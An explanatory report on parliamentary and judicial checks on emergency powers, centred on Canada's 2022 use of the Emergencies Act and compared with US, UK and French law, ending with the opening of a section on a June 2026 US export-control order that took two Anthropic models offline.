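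To receive the money, a claimant must give up any right to sue the government over the same emergency measures. Anyone unhappy with the minister's offer has three months to appeal to an assessor, who is a judge of the Federal Court. Nobody can sue ministers or officials personally for what they did in good faith, but the government remains liable.

The cabinet writes the detailed rules, including who is eligible, the deadline for claims and the maximum payment. The 2001 research paper records the complaint that this gives the cabinet too much control over the scheme. The judge hearing an appeal can award more than the maximum, which partly answers the complaint, but only for people who appeal.

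Section 63 requires the cabinet to start an inquiry within 60 days of the end of every emergency, and Parliament must have the report within 360 days. The inquiry examines the circumstances that led to the declaration and the measures the government took. It is the only check that does not depend on a parliamentary majority or a lawsuit. It cannot help anyone during the emergency, so its main use is to make ministers expect questions about their decisions afterwards.

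The cabinet under investigation sets the inquiry's terms of reference, and the Act does not spell out what evidence the inquiry can demand. The commission that held the first inquiry recommended giving future ones the power to order people to produce documents, access to everything the cabinet had seen, and more time. The Government of Canada agreed that the power to order documents and the extra time could help, but it wanted each future government to decide whether to share cabinet papers. A future inquiry might therefore have to judge a decision without seeing the advice behind it. As of October 2026, Parliament had not acted on any of these proposals and had last amended the Act in June 2023.

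### One declaration on the calendar

Suppose saboteurs destroy power lines in Ontario and Quebec, and the cabinet declares a public order emergency on Monday 1 March. Both Houses sit every weekday, with no holidays. The table gives the earliest and latest date for each step, counting from the day after the event that starts each period.

| Step | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration takes effect | 1 March | 1 March |
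| Minister tables the motion and reasons | 1 March | 10 March |
| Each House begins its debate | 2 March | 11 March |
| Each House votes on confirmation | 2 March | No deadline |
| Ministers table an order made on 2 March | 2 March | 4 March |
| Commons takes up a revocation motion filed on 8 March | 8 March | 11 March |
| Declaration expires, unless the cabinet renews it | 31 March | 31 March |
| Minister tables the motion to confirm a renewal issued on 31 March | 31 March | 9 April |
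| A thirty-day renewal issued on 31 March expires | 30 April | 30 April |
| Cabinet starts the inquiry, if the emergency ended on 31 March | 31 March | 30 May |
| Parliament receives the inquiry's report | When it is ready | Late March of the next year |

Both Houses could approve or reject the declaration on its second day if the government cooperates, but if the government is reluctant, debate might not begin until 11 March, more than a third of the way through the thirty days.

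The wait grows if the Houses take a break. Suppose they sit until Friday 5 March and return on Monday 22 March. Only four sitting days pass before the break, so the minister has until 24 March to table the motion, and the debate could begin as late as 25 March, six days before the declaration expires. The recall rule does not apply, because both Houses were sitting when the cabinet made the declaration. A revocation motion would not help during the break either, since its deadline also counts sitting days. Members would get the motion sooner if they had already been on a break on 1 March. They would have to return by 8 March, receive the motion that day and start debating it the next sitting day.

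Renewals have even weaker safeguards, because section 60 has no rule for recalling Parliament. If both Houses rose on 30 March for a break until 3 May, and the cabinet renewed the declaration for thirty days on 31 March, the renewal would expire on 30 April, before either House sat again. Ministers could recall Parliament early, and might come under strong pressure to do so, but the Act's wording would allow the emergency to last sixty days with no vote on the second thirty.

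## What happened when the Act was used in February 2022

The cabinet has declared an emergency under the *Emergencies Act* only once, on 14 February 2022, during protests against COVID-19 restrictions. The Commons was sitting, and a minister tabled the motion for confirmation two days later, so the long delays the Act permits did not occur. But police had cleared every major blockade before either House voted.

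### The protests and the declaration

From 15 January 2022, truck drivers entering Canada had to be fully vaccinated. Drivers who opposed the rule set out for Ottawa, and people with other complaints against the government joined them in what became known as the Freedom Convoy. They arrived on 28 January with hundreds of vehicles, blocked the streets around Parliament and said they would stay until governments dropped every COVID-19 mandate.

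Many of the protesters were peaceful, but residents lived with blaring horns, exhaust fumes and harassment. Protesters and their supporters also flooded the city's emergency phone lines. Thirteen families had to delay or reschedule cancer treatment at a children's hospital, according to the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Review of the Exercise of Powers and the Performance of Duties*. On 2 February the chief of the Ottawa police said there might be no policing solution to the protests.

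Other groups blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor, the busiest in the country. At Coutts, Alberta, the RCMP arrested eleven people on 14 February, seized 14 firearms and charged four of those arrested with conspiracy to commit murder.

The full cabinet discussed the Act on 13 February and left the decision to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. The proclamation issued the next day listed five grounds (Federal Court of Appeal, 2026). Three were economic: harm to the economy, to relations with trading partners and to supplies of essential goods. The others were a link between the blockades and serious violence, and the risk of more unrest.

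On 15 February the cabinet made two sets of rules. The first banned assemblies likely to breach the peace, for example by seriously disrupting trade, and banned travelling to them or supplying them. It also let officials require tow-truck operators to remove vehicles, for reasonable pay. The second required banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to freeze the assets of anyone directly or indirectly taking part in a banned activity.

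| February 2022 | Protests and police | Cabinet and Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Police clear the Ambassador Bridge | Cabinet leaves the decision to Trudeau |
| 14 | Crossings at Sarnia and Fort Erie, Ontario, reopen | Declaration of emergency |
| 15 | Crossings at Coutts and at Surrey, British Columbia, reopen | Cabinet makes the emergency rules |
| 16 | The last border blockade, in Manitoba, ends | Minister tables the motion and reasons |
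| 17 | Police begin making arrests in Ottawa | Commons begins its debate |
| 20 | The Ottawa protest ends | |
| 21 | | Commons confirms the declaration |
| 22 | | Senate begins its debate |
| 23 | | Cabinet revokes the declaration |

Most of the border crossings had reopened by the time the rules took effect, so the new powers could have made a large difference only in Ottawa. Police there arrested 196 people between 17 and 21 February and removed 115 vehicles. The Commons cancelled its sitting on 18 February because of the police operation outside.

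Private companies carried out the account freezes. Each company had to determine whether it held property belonging to someone the order covered, and report what it found to the RCMP or the intelligence service. The RCMP gave the companies information about roughly 57 people and organisations, and they froze about 257 accounts without needing a court order. The RCMP officer in charge later confirmed that police had acted on bare belief, without having to show reasonable grounds. Account holders had no procedure for disputing the decision.

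The freezes, arrests and towing had therefore achieved their purpose by the time members voted on the evening of 21 February. A vote against the declaration could not have undone the days people had spent without access to their money.

### What members of Parliament knew

When the minister tabled the motion on 16 February, members received the proclamation, the cabinet's reasons for it and a report on its consultations with the provinces, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The consultation report showed that most provinces had told the cabinet that they could cope and that a declaration would be unnecessary or divisive. Only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland appear to have supported one.

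Members did not receive the advice behind the decision, much of which came out at the inquiry months later. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) had concluded that the protests did not meet the definition of a security threat in its governing statute, which the *Emergencies Act* also uses. The head of the RCMP had written to the public safety minister's chief of staff that police had "not yet exhausted all available tools". She later testified that she had been unable to present this view when ministers met on 13 February.

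The last advice Trudeau received was a memorandum from the country's most senior civil servant, who recommended the declaration. She thought the situation met the legal definition but warned that this conclusion might be "vulnerable to challenge". She also promised a more detailed threat assessment, which officials did not supply before the declaration.

A member who had read all this might still have voted yes. The director of CSIS eventually agreed with the decision, even though his service's assessment had not changed. But members would have known that the legal basis was doubtful and could have asked ministers about it.

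The government has never published its legal opinion. At the inquiry, ministers indicated that they had relied on advice that the definition could be read more broadly in the *Emergencies Act* than in the CSIS statute. They would not waive solicitor-client privilege, so neither Parliament nor the public could check the reasoning on the point that later decided the court case.

Party discipline also limited how freely members could vote. Trudeau's Liberals had no majority and depended on the New Democratic Party. On the day of the vote, he suggested that opposing the motion would show a lack of trust in the government. Many took this to mean that the motion was a vote of confidence, which a government must win to stay in office, and the last election had been only five months earlier. The Liberal member Nathaniel Erskine-Smith told the House that he would have voted no if confidence had not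 been at stake.

The Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151. The Liberals and New Democrats voted for it, and the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois voted against. Because the government needed another party's support, this was a harder test than a majority government would face. But the vote became a confidence vote, so members had to decide whether they wanted an election as well as whether the emergency was real.

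### The Senate and the revocation

The government moved its motion in the Senate on 21 February, and senators debated it over the next two days. Several were openly sceptical, and many were independents whose votes the government could not count on. The cabinet revoked the declaration on 23 February, before the debate had finished. The government then withdrew the motion, so the Senate never voted on it.

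Critics suspected that the cabinet had revoked the powers to avoid a defeat in the Senate. Two days earlier, ministers had asked the Commons to keep the powers in force, although the streets of Ottawa were already clear. But the emergency may simply have ended. Trudeau said the situation was no longer an emergency, Ontario lifted its own emergency the same day, and the RCMP was by then telling banks that the people it had named no longer seemed to be taking part in banned activities. The timing fits both explanations, and no published evidence shows that fear of defeat changed the date.

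The declaration had lasted nine days out of a possible thirty. The joint committee responsible for overseeing the use of emergency powers did not begin work until 24 March, so it had no chance to revoke or amend an order, or to report while the powers were in use. Perrin Beatty, who had sponsored the Act as a minister, told the committee that it was meant mainly to provide continuing oversight throughout a crisis.

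### The inquiry's answer

On 25 April 2022 the cabinet appointed Justice Paul Rouleau to lead the inquiry that the Act requires. The Government of Canada says his commission reviewed more than 85,000 documents and interviewed 139 people. The commission also heard public testimony from Trudeau and eight other ministers. The cabinet let it see the information ministers had when they decided to use the Act. This was only the fourth time since 1867 that a government had opened cabinet secrets to an inquiry.

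Rouleau released the Public Order Emergency Commission's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the 2022 Public Order Emergency* (2023) on 17 February 2023, with 56 recommendations. He found that the cabinet had met the Act's very high threshold. He considered the Ottawa protest unlawful and at risk of becoming more dangerous. He wrote that "credible and compelling evidence" supported a reasonable belief in an emergency (quoted in Spratt, 2023, *Rouleau's Emergencies Act report has sharp words for the Ottawa Police Service*).

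He reached this conclusion "with reluctance" and thought the emergency should never have arisen. CTV News reported his finding that governments could have avoided using the Act if not for a series of policing failures and the inability of politicians at all levels to "rise above politics". He called this a failure of federalism. PressProgress' *Emergencies Act Inquiry Points Blame at Doug Ford's 'Absence'* highlighted his criticism of Ontario's premier for staying out of efforts to resolve the crisis.

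Opponents of the declaration pointed to Rouleau's hesitation. Carpay argued in an opinion piece that the evidence supported Rouleau's reluctance better than it supported his conclusion.

### The courts' answer

The first lawsuit reached the Federal Court on 17 February 2022, four days before the Commons voted. Others followed from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the Canadian Constitution Foundation and a group of protesters, two of whom had lost access to their bank accounts. The government argued that the cases no longer mattered because the emergency was over. Justice Richard Mosley heard them anyway, partly because future cabinets would need to know when they could use the Act.

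In January 2024 Mosley ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that the cabinet had exceeded its legal powers. The proclamation covered all of Canada, but outside Ottawa the police were coping by using ordinary laws and court injunctions. The weapons at Coutts were the only clear sign of serious violence, and the RCMP had dealt with them under the Criminal Code. Mosley accepted that the economic harm was real, but he did not think it amounted to violence against people or property.

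He admitted that the case was difficult. He had at first leaned towards the government, and wrote that he might have agreed with the decision if he had been one of the people making it. He would also have found that there was a threat to the security of Canada if Parliament had left that phrase undefined.

The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. The judges found that the cabinet's explanation to Parliament contained little hard evidence of serious violence beyond Coutts. Much of the rest described what might happen. The cabinet also mentioned bomb threats to Vancouver hospitals but acknowledged that nobody had established a link to the convoy.

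The judges said CSIS's assessment did not bind ministers but deserved substantial weight. Ministers who disagreed with it could have asked for another, and the senior civil servant did request one on 14 February. The cabinet declared the emergency before the second assessment was complete.

The judges thought the cabinet had misunderstood the problem when it concluded that no other law could deal with the situation, as the Act requires. Ottawa's police had enough legal powers but too few officers, and the emergency rules did not provide more officers. Ontario could have sent provincial police or brought in officers from elsewhere. The cabinet had also failed to engage with the provinces that said they could manage.

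The government's lawyers argued that using the armed forces would have been neither safe nor effective, but secrecy hurt their case. The minutes of the ministers' last meeting before the declaration showed that they had considered the idea, but the government had blacked out the details, so the judges could not tell why ministers had rejected it.

Both courts also found violations of the Charter of Rights. The ban on assemblies infringed freedom of expression because it made attending a disruptive protest a crime, even for people who behaved peacefully. The economic order infringed the right against unreasonable searches. Mosley reasoned that the government had in effect enlisted the banks as its subordinates, so the Charter still applied when private companies searched records and froze accounts. In a summary of its ruling, the Federal Court of Appeal called the way the order worked "ad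 hoc and fraught with confusion".

Mark Carney's government applied to the Supreme Court on 17 March 2026 (Nardi, 2026, *Liberal government appeals Emergencies Act decisions to the Supreme Court*). It argues that the lower courts judged the cabinet with "20/20 hindsight" and that their reasoning "neuters" the Act (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*). Mosley gave the hindsight complaint some support when he acknowledged having a fuller record than ministers did. The complaint is weaker against the appeal judges, who relied mainly on what the cabinet had written or received by the time of the declaration and on the reasons it gave Parliament two days later.

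In October, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, along with cross-appeals by the two civil liberties groups (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). It has not yet ruled, so the finding that the declaration was unlawful stands for now.

### Why the inquiry and the courts disagreed

Rouleau and the judges largely agreed on the facts. They applied almost the same test to the evidence, looking for "credible and compelling" support for the cabinet's belief, but they disagreed about what the evidence had to prove.

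Rouleau thought reasonable people could differ over words such as "threat" and "serious", which gave the cabinet some latitude. The appeal judges held that Parliament had removed most of that latitude by borrowing the CSIS definition. They required evidence pointing to bodily harm or violence against property, and blocked trade was neither. A cabinet could reasonably fear the protests without meeting that standard. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency*, a legal commentary, also identifies these objective limits as central to the outcome.

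Rouleau thought that poor policing and political squabbling had helped cause a real emergency, while the judges thought they showed that existing laws would have been enough if the authorities had used them properly. The judges were wary of letting a federal cabinet take over whenever a province declined to act, because the Act refers to a province's capacity and authority, not its willingness.

The two processes also had different purposes. The cabinet had asked Rouleau to examine the circumstances of the declaration and whether the measures were appropriate and effective, while the judges had to decide whether the declaration was lawful. According to iNFOnews, Rouleau acknowledged that his instructions did not explicitly require him to decide whether the declaration was justified, and that his opinion on the point would not bind a court. Unless the Supreme Court finds the declaration lawful,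 Canada will have an official finding that the decision was appropriate and a final judgment that it was illegal.

### A working check or a formality

The first argument for Parliament's role is the timing. Ministers gave written reasons within two days, the Commons debated and voted within a week, and the powers ended three weeks before their expiry date. In 1970, by contrast, the cabinet kept its emergency powers for about a month after the head of the RCMP advised that the force no longer needed them. Knowing from the start that it would face two votes and an inquiry may also have made the 2022 cabinet more careful, although nobody can measure the effect.

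Sceptics can point out that members voted after the powers had served their purpose, without seeing the most important advice and under the threat of an election. The Senate did not vote. Two courts have since found the emergency declaration unlawful, despite the Commons' approval.

On this evidence, the confirmation vote did little to restrain the cabinet in 2022. The duty to give Parliament reasons did more, because ministers had to put their case in writing within 48 hours and judges later tested the declaration against that document. Lawfare presents Canada as a notable exception to a drift towards government by emergency decree, but credits the courts for this. However, account holders waited almost two years for the first ruling, and the court case will soon be five years old.

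A single nine-day emergency is also a poor test of the Act's expiry date and renewal rules, because it ended before either applied. These provisions would matter more in a longer emergency, when members have time to learn what is happening and can still change it with a vote.

### Proposals to change Parliament's role

The joint committee heard from 79 witnesses and reported more than two years after the emergency. It wanted Parliament to appoint any future committee within 48 hours of a declaration, and proposed writing this into the confirmation motion. The future committee would work only while the emergency lasted and leave the later review to the inquiry.

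Witnesses had disagreed about that last point. Nomi Claire Lazar, a professor at the University of Ottawa, warned that two overlapping investigations would confuse the public and make the fact-finding look political. Beatty thought it would be healthy in a democracy if the two investigations reached different conclusions. The committee also proposed that Parliament review the whole Act after each use, or every ten years if nobody uses it.

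Several of Rouleau's recommendations would improve the information behind the decision. The cabinet would keep a thorough written record of how it decided to declare an emergency, and would give ministers the views of the police in writing. It would also give the inquiry a full statement of its factual and legal grounds, including the justice minister's view on whether the declaration complied with the Act. This would partly make up for the withheld legal opinion, though only after the emergency had ended. Rouleau also suggested sending legal challenges straight to the Federal Court of Appeal to speed them up.

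None of Commissioner Rouleau's 22 recommendations on the Act would set a deadline for the confirmation vote or give members access to secret evidence before they vote. The McDonald Commission had tried to solve the problem of access to secret evidence in 1981.

The Government of Canada replied in March 2024 that it would consult on all 22 proposals. It agreed that a fuller record and statement of reasons could help an inquiry, but suggested that the explanation it had given Parliament in 2022 served much the same purpose. It also noted that people could already bring court challenges in the Federal Court. It promised no amendments and set no timetable, although Rouleau had asked for one. Parliament has not acted on either set of proposals, so a future cabinet could again finish using its emergency powers before the committee meant to oversee them is set up.

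## Whether votes and expiry dates restrain governments in other countries

Canada's lapse rule let the 2022 emergency declaration stay in force without a Senate vote. Other democracies have different lapse rules, and some have used their emergency laws far more often.

| Law | Deadline for the legislature to vote | If it does not vote |
|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act (1976) | None with any consequence | The emergency continues, and the president can renew it every year |
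| Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) | None | The emergency continues until its expiry date |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | Seven days after ministers present the regulations | The regulations end |
| France's state of emergency law (1955) | Twelve days | The emergency ends |

### The United States

In the early 1970s the US Senate formed a committee to study the only national emergency it knew to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found four in force, and this discovery led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's history *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

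A president who declares an emergency under the Act gains access to special powers in other statutes. The emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice, which the president can do any number of times without Congress's agreement. The legal scholar Elizabeth Goitein pointed out in an interview on KTTZ (2025) that the Act does not define a national emergency or set criteria for one.

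Congress had a strong check at first. A majority in each chamber could cancel an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. This was a *legislative veto*, which lets one or both chambers cancel an executive act without passing a law. Lawfare's *The Supreme Court's Contribution to the Confrontation Over Emergency Powers* says the missing definition mattered less while Congress could reject a declaration it thought unjustified.

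The Act also required each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency. One supporter said in the debate that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with the problem. A Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, but the researchers found no sign of another such review for the next 25 years. Congress skipped the meetings because emergencies continued whether or not it held them.

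The legislative veto did not last either. Jagdish Chadha came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge let him remain after finding that deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such a decision, and the House of Representatives cancelled this one.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not do this. The House's resolution changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress, which made it legislation that had to pass both chambers and go to the president. Two weeks later the Court upheld a ruling against a veto that required votes by both chambers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains.

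Hundreds of statutes contained legislative vetoes. Courts have generally removed the veto and left the rest of the statute in force, so presidents kept powers that Congress had granted on the understanding that it could cancel their use. Justice William Rehnquist objected in his dissent because he thought Congress would not have granted the power without the veto.

In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, told colleagues that a disagreement between Congress and the president would end in an impasse under either version, but under the old version a simple majority would have won. Now opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency in force.

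Congress tested the new version in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border. The House voted 245 to 182 to revoke the declaration eleven days later, and the Senate agreed in March by 59 to 41, although Trump's party controlled it. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. A second attempt that autumn failed in the same way.

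By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to revoke an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. One had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, after President Biden had already said he would end it.

The right to force a vote may once have led a president to end an emergency before any vote took place. In October 2005 a member of the House introduced a resolution against an emergency that President George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina. The committee had fifteen days before the member could try to bring the resolution to the floor. Bush revoked the emergency on the fourteenth day. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that he wanted to avoid the vote.

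Without effective limits, emergencies accumulate. The Fulcrum reports that more than 50 are in force in the United States, many of them decades old. Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, he had declared a new one over the electricity grid (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026).

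Most of the older emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and groups, and few people in Congress want to end those. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) was more concerned about emergency orders on domestic matters. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued roughly as many of these as any president since 2000 had issued in four or eight years. The count is rough because it includes any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency". Diamond's main example is the energy emergency of January 2025, which Trump renewed a year later without giving further reasons. A Canadian cabinet would have had to review its orders and send Parliament a report.

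### The tariff emergencies

The largest recent test was over tariffs. In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies, mostly about illegal drugs, and used them to put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over the trade deficit and put tariffs on goods from almost every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which no president had used for tariffs before.

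The Senate voted to revoke the Canadian emergency by 51 to 48 in April 2025 and by 50 to 46 in October, when it also voted by 51 to 47 to revoke the worldwide emergency. House leaders prevented a vote in their chamber for almost a year. The National Emergencies Act sets its deadlines in calendar days, so the House adopted rules under which those days did not count. The House had also suspended the Act's procedures for particular emergencies in 2019 and 2021.

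Those rules ran out in January 2026, and the House refused to extend them. On 11 February it voted 219 to 211 to revoke the Canadian emergency, with several Republicans in favour, according to Ya Libnan's *US House overturns Trump's Canada tariffs in rare bipartisan rebuke* (2026). Because this was a new resolution, the Senate had to vote again. The resolution went to a Senate committee the next day, the last step that Congress Docket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* records. The emergency was still in force, although majorities in both chambers had now voted against it.

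Nine days later the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the law lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority found no other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Court did not decide whether the drug trade or the trade deficit was an emergency, and Diamond notes that courts often decline to decide that question. Because lower courts had paused their own rulings during the appeals, importers paid the tariffs for about a year.

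Trump replaced them with a 10 percent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Congress was unlikely to do so with elections approaching, and it did not. The tariff expired on 24 July. New duties under Section 301 of the same Act took effect that day, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026). The expiry rule ended the Section 122 tariff on schedule, but it could not stop the government from continuing the policy under another section.

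Congress has not been consistent about restraining the president. In June 2026 both chambers passed a resolution against the war with Iran, by 50 to 48 in the Senate. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). In September Congress passed a Russia sanctions bill that gave the president more power over tariffs. DeLuca (2026), in *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power*, argued that members could no longer blame the president alone for the results.

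### The United Kingdom

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much stricter on paper. Ministers can make emergency regulations at once, but must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations end seven days later unless both Houses approve them. They end after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. If Parliament is on a long break, it must meet within five days. The two Houses can also amend the regulations, so members don't have to accept or reject them as a whole.

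No government has ever used these powers. In 2020, ministers instead imposed England's COVID-19 lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which gives Parliament 28 days to approve urgent regulations, not counting long breaks. The lockdown became law on 26 March, and the Commons approved it on 4 May, more than five weeks later.

For other measures, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week. Its temporary powers expired after two years, and every six months ministers had to ask the Commons to agree that the powers "should not yet expire". MPs agreed by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. In October 2021 they agreed without a recorded vote.

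MPs could not amend the motion, so an MP who disliked the powers to detain infectious people could object only by voting against everything, including help for the health service. The votes still had some effect. Ministers gave up about a dozen provisions around the time of the second vote, when they had to justify the rest. In September 2020, many governing-party MPs threatened to rebel, and ministers promised to let the Commons vote on major national restrictions before they took effect, where possible.

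### France

The French cabinet can declare a state of emergency by decree, but only an act of parliament can extend it beyond twelve days. President François Hollande's government declared one on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. It let officials order house searches and confine people to their homes without first asking a judge. Parliament extended it six times. The table gives the votes in the National Assembly, the elected lower house of 577 members.

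| Vote | Extension | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Three months | 551 | 6 |
| February 2016 | Three months | 212 | 31 |
| May 2016 | Two months | 46 | 20 |
| July 2016 | Six months | 489 | 26 |
| December 2016 | About seven months | 288 | 32 |
| July 2017 | Three and a half months | 137 | 13 |

The emergency lasted almost two years, even though Parliament had to approve each extension. The powers it granted changed between extensions. By May 2016 police had carried out more than 3,000 searches and were finding less, and the law passed that month left out the search power. On 14 July Hollande announced that the emergency would end on the 26th. That night an attacker drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week Parliament had extended the emergency for six months and restored the search power.

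Under French law, an extension of emergency powers also ends fifteen days after the government resigns. The prime minister's resignation in December 2016 therefore forced Parliament to vote weeks earlier than planned. Parliament used that vote to suspend the fifteen-day rule for the coming elections.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new security law was enacted. The law put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law, including searches, which now needed a judge's approval. Parliament set these provisions to expire at the end of 2020, postponed the expiry, and made most of them permanent in 2021.

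### What comparisons across many countries show

About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, scored constitutions on how much power an emergency gives the executive and how easily it can declare one. Their *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) compared these scores with what happened after natural disasters. It found that more people died, after allowing for the severity of the disaster, in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Governments also violated basic rights more where declaring an emergency was easier.

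The first result surprised the authors, who favour the explanation that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Another possible explanation is that countries with weak institutions both write such constitutions and handle disasters badly. The scores come from constitutional texts, whereas the Canadian, American and British rules are in ordinary statutes, so the study provides little evidence about the confirmation votes described here.

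For *The Bound Executive* (2021), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed the legal response to the pandemic in more than a hundred countries and recorded who had taken part in it. They found that legislatures, courts and regional governments had constrained national executives in many countries. In Israel, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the security service could not keep tracking the phones of infected people unless the government sought legislation.

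This is good evidence that executives do not always govern alone in a crisis. It is weaker evidence that the constraints changed much, because a legislature that approves everything still counts as taking part. A pandemic also leaves more time for debate than an attack or a software flaw.

### Do legislatures defer whatever the law says?

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, expected legislatures to renew emergency powers too readily. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed that the executive act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority could continue the emergency for about two months. The next renewal would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. A modest minority could then end an emergency that had become routine. He also wanted opposition parties to hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency.

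South Africa's constitution has a mild version of this, requiring a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones. The government avoided this rule during the pandemic by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend the declaration month by month without a vote, and it lasted two years.

The French votes suggest how Ackerman's scheme might work in practice. If each extension counts as one step, the third, in May 2016, would have needed 70 percent of the votes, and the government got just under that. But only 66 members voted, and a government that needed more votes would have brought more of its supporters to the chamber. All the later French votes easily exceeded 80 percent, as did both recorded British votes. In Canada, where the parties were divided, the 2022 declaration won 55 percent, which would have been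 enough only for the first step. Rising thresholds seem to help most when an emergency is already controversial, and to do little when the public is frightened and the parties agree.

Jacob Gersen made a different case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature that must decide again later will know more than it did at first, and an executive that wants a renewal has a reason to share what it knows. Those who want the measure to continue also have to get it passed again. France's experience supports this argument only in part. The National Assembly's law committee monitored the emergency closely, and in January 2016 its chairman concluded that most of the benefit had already passed. The Assembly still extended the emergency the next month, though it dropped the search powers in May.

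Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that any such design can work. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argued that legislatures lack the information and speed to second-guess an executive in a crisis, and that members gain little from trying. They regarded the National Emergencies Act and similar laws of the 1970s as failures, and argued that the main restraints on presidents are public opinion and elections rather than legal procedures.

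The theory that legislators defer to the executive in an emergency fits votes taken in the first weeks of a frightening one, such as the French vote of 551 to 6 and Canada's October 1970 vote of 190 to 16. It does not easily explain the American votes of 2019, 2025 and 2026, when members of Congress did not defer. A majority of each chamber, including some members of the president's own party, opposed him and lost because the law required two-thirds. If the border emergency had needed approval within 30 days, the same House and Senate votes would have ended it in March 2019. Some senators might have voted differently if they had known their votes would count, but the margin in the Senate was 18 votes.

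### The features that seem to matter

The lapse rule, under which emergency powers expire unless the legislature approves them, has the clearest effect. In France, it made the executive win a parliamentary majority six times. Chadha does not bar such a rule in the United States if Congress gives its approval by passing a law, as Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 already requires.

Several bills would extend the idea to national emergencies. The ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019 would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Aftergood, 2019, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*). The Congressional Budget Office still expected members to approve most declarations. A later bill (GovInfo) allowed 20 days on which each chamber was in session, which could take much longer on the calendar. A new version dates from June (Rep. Roy's office, 2026,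 *ARTICLE ONE Act*). Somin was still calling for reform in November (2026, *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*), but any such bill needs either the signature of a president whose powers it would reduce or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

A strict lapse rule also needs to cover the other laws a government could use. British ministers chose the Public Health Act over the Civil Contingencies Act, South Africa's government chose a state of disaster over a state of emergency, and Trump moved from Section 122 to Section 301. Each government kept its policy by using a law that required the legislature's approval later or not at all.

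Repeated votes are more useful if members can remove one power and keep the rest. The French parliament could drop the search powers in May 2016 because it was passing a new law, while British MPs had to accept or reject the whole package. Courts provide a further check because judges do not depend on the government's majority. But they tend to rule late, and mostly on what the statute permits. If a statute gives the executive a broad power without defining an emergency, courts have little to enforce.

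## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US government had no emergency law for AI in June 2026, so it used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. The Department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Congress had not voted on it, and no court had ruled on it.

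### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through the Project Glasswing programme.

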